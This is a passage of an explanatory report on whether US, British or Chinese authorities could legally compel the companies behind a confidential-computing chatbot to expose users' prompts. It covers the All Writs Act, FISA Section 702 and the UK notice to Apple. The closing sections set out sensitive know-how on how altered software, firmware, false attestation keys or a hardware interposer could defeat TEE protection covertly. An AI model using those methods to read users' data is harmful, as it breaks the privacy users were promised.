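**France** has jurisdiction over the hospital, which holds the original records in readable form. A French judge could therefore order the hospital to hand over the file without involving the chatbot. To obtain the server, French authorities would have to ask Germany through a standard EU procedure.

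The table shows what would happen to these claims if the server moved or the companies changed.

| Arrangement | US order to the service provider | US order to the cloud operator | Whose police can seize the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies American, server in Frankfurt | Yes | Yes | Germany's |
| Both companies American, server in Virginia | Yes | Yes | The United States' |
| American service provider, German operator with no US business, server in Frankfurt | Yes | Probably not | Germany's |
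| Both companies European with no US business, server in Frankfurt | Probably not | Probably not | Germany's |

Moving the server changes only the last column. Proof that it is in Frankfurt would therefore not weaken a US order to either company or give that company new grounds to challenge the order. It would help the hospital show that it had kept a promise to process patients' data in the EU. The hospital would also know which country's police could enter the building, and that the machine was not in somebody's workshop.

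The last column matters more here than on an ordinary cloud. The companies have no readable prompts to hand over, so anyone who wants them has to get at the running machine or its software. Proof that the machine is in Frankfurt would show that US agents could not simply walk in. But a US court might try to order the operator to have its own technicians there access the machine or its software. That would be an order to change the system rather than to produce existing data.

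## Could a government order a company to break the protection?

To read prompts inside a TEE, a government would have to make a company change the system, for instance by approving altered software or letting agents open a server. No such order against a confidential inference service is on public record, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because most of the powers that could support one also impose secrecy. The closest precedents concern locked phones, encrypted backups and data centres.

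### The iPhone orders of 2016

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets US federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order, issued under the Act, that required a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. Courts applying that decision ask how closely the company is connected to the case, how much the order would burden it, and whether investigators need its help.

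In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California used the Act against Apple. The FBI had the iPhone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, but the phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The judge ordered Apple to write a version of its software without that limit, so that the FBI could keep guessing. Apple had to sign the software, because the phone would run only software that Apple had signed, and tie it to that phone's identifier so that it would not run on any other phone.

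Apple refused. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and it argued that Congress had never given courts the power to order it. Two weeks later, a magistrate judge in New York rejected a similar request in a drug case, partly because Congress had considered imposing such duties but had not done so. No higher court settled the disagreement. The FBI got into the California phone with outside help, and someone supplied the passcode for the New York phone, so the government withdrew both requests.

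A client that accepts only approved measurements is much like a phone that accepts only software signed by Apple. In both cases, investigators need the approver's help. A prosecutor could argue that a provider that updates its software every few weeks can easily write one more version. The provider could reply that the software the FBI wanted from Apple was for a single phone in the FBI's possession, whereas altered server software would run in a live service that other people use.

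The FBI also wanted data already on the phone, whereas capturing future prompts would normally require a wiretap order. US wiretap law already obliges companies to give technical help with a minimum of interference to their services. In 2003 a federal appeals court considered an FBI request for a company's help in listening to conversations in a car through its emergency-call system. The court held that the law could require such help, but not in this case, because the emergency service stopped working while the FBI listened. A provider could cite that ruling against an order that would take its chatbot offline, but the ruling would be less useful against an order that left the chatbot running normally.

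The government sought the California order openly. Courts can also seal such orders and forbid the company to tell anyone about them.

### Section 702 and access to equipment

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) does not require a court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves general procedures once a year, and officials then choose the targets, who must be non-Americans believed to be abroad. Goitein (2026), a critic of the law at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Senate that gathering foreign intelligence need only be a significant purpose of the collection, and that foreign intelligence includes information about US foreign affairs. The French hospital's patient could therefore become a target without being suspected of a crime. The number of targets rose from 291,824 in 2024 to 349,823 in 2025.

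The government serves a *directive* on a company, which must then provide the "information, facilities, or assistance" needed and keep the operation secret. The company can challenge the directive before the surveillance court. If it ignores a valid directive, it faces fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center.

It is unclear whether "assistance" includes rewriting software. In 2017 the government told senators that it had not yet asked the court to make a company alter its encryption, and no published ruling since then has settled the question.

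Which companies have to help is also uncertain. In 2022 an unnamed company persuaded the court that it was not an "electronic communication service provider" and so did not have to obey. The court examined each of the company's services, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2023), and a higher court agreed with the result. NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill* cites unnamed sources who say the case concerned a data centre service. The judges apparently found that the service did not itself let users send or receive messages.

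Congress widened the definition in April 2024. It now also covers any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Hotels and similar lodging, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt.

This definition depends on custody, so it seems to cover a cloud operator that cannot read prompts but has access to its own servers. The service provider was probably covered before 2024, because the older definition included companies that process data for the public.

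The Senate Intelligence Committee meant the change to be narrow. Its *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), printed in the Congressional Record, limits the new definition to the kind of service in the 2022 case and calls the number of companies "extremely small". The Justice Department promised Congress a classified list of them and a report every six months. But the statute does not contain this limit. The privacy group EPIC (2025) explains that the statute's drafters chose broad words to conceal which kind of provider they meant. In December 2025, a coalition letter published by the Brennan Center (2025) still called the definition "dangerously overbroad" and warned that the government could use it against commercial landlords.

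Many companies cannot pick out one target's messages. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, argues that such a company might have to give National Security Agency (NSA) staff direct access to its equipment. A cloud operator housing confidential VMs would be in that position. No public ruling confirms this reading of the law, but the statute's wording makes it plausible.

### Where Section 702 stood in December 2026

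Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. Directives issued before that date stay in force until they expire, and the court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Companies that comply also keep their protection from lawsuits. According to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), the court gave its last yearly approval in March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. It is less clear whether the government could now serve a first directive on a company that had none in June.

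The senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and others insist on reforms first. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Most of the argument is about requiring a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages, a requirement that would not protect a French patient. One Senate bill would also narrow the definition of a provider, which would matter more to cloud operators.

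If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This test is much stricter, but the government could still compel help, because FISA's original provisions let the court direct a communications company, landlord or custodian to give technical assistance in secret.

### Britain's notice to Apple

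The British government can give a company a *technical capability notice* under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The notice obliges the company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. This can mean changing the service, according to Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group involved in a legal challenge to the power. A judicial commissioner must approve each notice, and investigators still need separate authorisation, such as a warrant, to obtain anyone's data. The company may not reveal the notice without the government's permission.

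The known notice to Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices. Apple cannot read data protected this way, so the case closely resembles an order against a service provider that has designed its service so that it cannot read users' prompts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Apple withdraws the setting from British users |
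| April 2025 | The Investigatory Powers Tribunal reveals that Apple is challenging the government's power to issue notices |
| August 2025 | The US intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, announces that Britain has agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data |
| October 2025 | The *Financial Times* reports that Britain issued a new order in September |
| February 2026 | The British information regulator upholds the Home Office's refusal to confirm or deny a notice |
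| July 2026 | Apple begins a second claim, after the tribunal dismissed the first because circumstances had changed |
| November 2026 | The tribunal confirms that Apple received a notice |

Most of this history comes from the November judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). The regulator's decision is in the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). The government had argued that even confirming the notice would damage national security. The judges disagreed, remarking that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it, according to Stanciuc's *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026).

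They did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that should follow in the first half of 2027. The notice's contents remain secret. After the ruling, a government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies, according to Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026).

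The secrecy also limited what Apple could tell the US government. Senator Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the Attorney General and Vice President but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

Apple removed the protection openly, so British users could see that they had lost it, but Apple could not tell them whether a notice was the reason. It said only that it had "never built a backdoor or master key", The Record reported at the time. Martin thinks Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the setting, but outsiders cannot check this without the text of the notice. Users elsewhere could still switch the setting on as of 21 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

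An AI company could respond the same way by turning off its confidential mode in one country. The British power applies to telecommunications operators, which the Act defines broadly. A chatbot company might count as one, but no published ruling has applied the power to an AI service.

### China's duties to assist

China's Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires telecommunications and internet companies to give the authorities technical interfaces and help with decryption in terrorism cases. The country's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Neither law mentions TEEs, and there is little public evidence of how officials apply them to encrypted services. A client should probably assume that a Chinese service provider or cloud operator would find an order to break the protection very hard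 to refuse.

### Who could comply, and what would show?

Whatever its legal powers, a government has to find a company that is able to carry out its order. The table does not cover whether each order would be lawful, which no court has decided in most cases.

| Order | Who could comply | Is one company enough? | Could it single out one user? | Trace in a log or fleet list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve altered server software | Service provider | Usually | Yes, if the software can recognise the user | A new version in the transparency log |
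| Approve a machine that agents control | Service provider | Yes, if the agents supply the machine | Only if the provider can steer the user to it | A new entry in the fleet list |
| Give a user an altered app | Service provider | Sometimes; an app store may have to help | Yes | None |
| Admit agents to a server | Cloud operator | Yes, to reach the server | Only if the operator knows which server the user reaches | None |
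| Alter the host's software | Cloud operator | Yes | The same | None, unless someone also measures and logs the host's software |
| Sign malicious firmware | Chip maker | No; someone has to install it | The same | Usually none; the quote may show a new firmware version |
| Certify a false attestation key | Chip maker | No; someone has to divert the user's connection | Yes, by diverting only that user | An unlisted chip, unless the certificate names a listed one |

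A service provider could obey the first two orders without leaving any public evidence, unless it keeps the log or list and its clients refuse anything not recorded there.

**The service provider** is the most useful company to a government because it controls the approvals. It may not know who sent each request. Apple's service, for example, hides users' internet addresses behind another company's relay. But software inside the TEE reads every prompt, so an altered version could search for a name or telephone number and copy only the conversations that contain it.

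A secrecy order could stop the provider from explaining that version's log entry, but the entry would still be there. But Apple promises to publish each production version within 90 days, so an altered one might run for weeks before outsiders could study it. Where outsiders cannot rebuild the software from its source code, as the auditors found with WhatsApp, a suspicious version is also harder to recognise.

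An altered client app bypasses the log. The client protects the user only if it performs its checks, and the service provider usually writes it. As in the San Bernardino case, a company that controls a phone's software might be able to tie an altered version to one device. That version could skip attestation or send a copy of each prompt elsewhere. App stores normally give everyone the same version, which makes this harder for a company that does not control the phone. A client written by someone independent of the provider would make it harder still.

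**The cloud operator** can reach the machine but may not know whose prompts are on it. This is an obstacle when a public chatbot runs on thousands of servers. It mostly goes away if the French hospital rents its own confidential VM, because the operator then knows which server to open. Dedicated hardware keeps other customers off the machine, but it also makes a targeted order easier to carry out.

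**The chip maker** has the greatest technical power but the weakest connection to the user. It usually has no access to a processor after selling it, so Section 702 seems a poor fit. Under the All Writs Act, it could argue that it is too remote from the case. If the chip maker did help, a fleet list might not reveal it. If an order forced Intel to use its copy of a listed chip's root key, agents could sign false quotes that appeared to come from an approved machine. They would still need someone to divert the user's connection.

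### Why a passive measurement may leave no public trace

Suppose a court orders the cloud operator to let agents attach a passive interposer to a server that is already on the fleet list.

The processor and the measured software stay the same, so the fleet list and the transparency log are still correct, and the client accepts the server's quotes. If the agents extract the keys that protect users' connections, they can read the prompts that reach that server.

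The service provider has approved no new software or machine, so it has nothing to add to either record.

The operation could leave traces elsewhere. Someone has to switch off the server to fit the device, although users would take this for an ordinary repair. The TEE.fail method also requires control of the host's operating system, and a service that measures the host's software might detect the change. If opening the case erased a key that clients require, the service provider would have to enrol the server again, so the government would have to deceive the provider or compel it as well.

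The operator would also have door records, camera footage and repair tickets. But it keeps those records itself, and a secrecy order could forbid it from showing them to anyone.

### Does the design deter secret orders or redirect them?

On an ordinary service, an employee can copy one customer's prompts in minutes without anyone outside the company knowing. Confidential inference makes this slower and riskier, because engineers have to write altered software or technicians have to tamper with a server, and more people learn about the order. If the altered software is recorded in a public log, that record remains after the order expires. The design also gives companies better arguments against an order, since US judges consider the burden on the company and British ministers must consider whether a notice is technically feasible. A government that needs secrecy might break into the user's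 phone instead.

The opposing view is that the government would send the order to someone else. A chatbot's maker is known to its users and has a reputation to protect and lawyers to defend it. Apple fought an order in 2016 and is fighting another in Britain. Users generally do not know who houses the servers, owns the building or repairs the machines. Goitein complains that the 2024 law lets the government demand help from a "dizzying range" of US companies and organisations. A small hosting company has less money for a long case and fewer customers who would notice if it lost.

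The first view is more convincing for surveillance of many users, because tampering on that scale is hard to hide. The second is stronger when the target is a single valuable one on a known server, because one cloud operator might be able to comply alone. The service provider might never find out, and could honestly tell its users that it had received no order.
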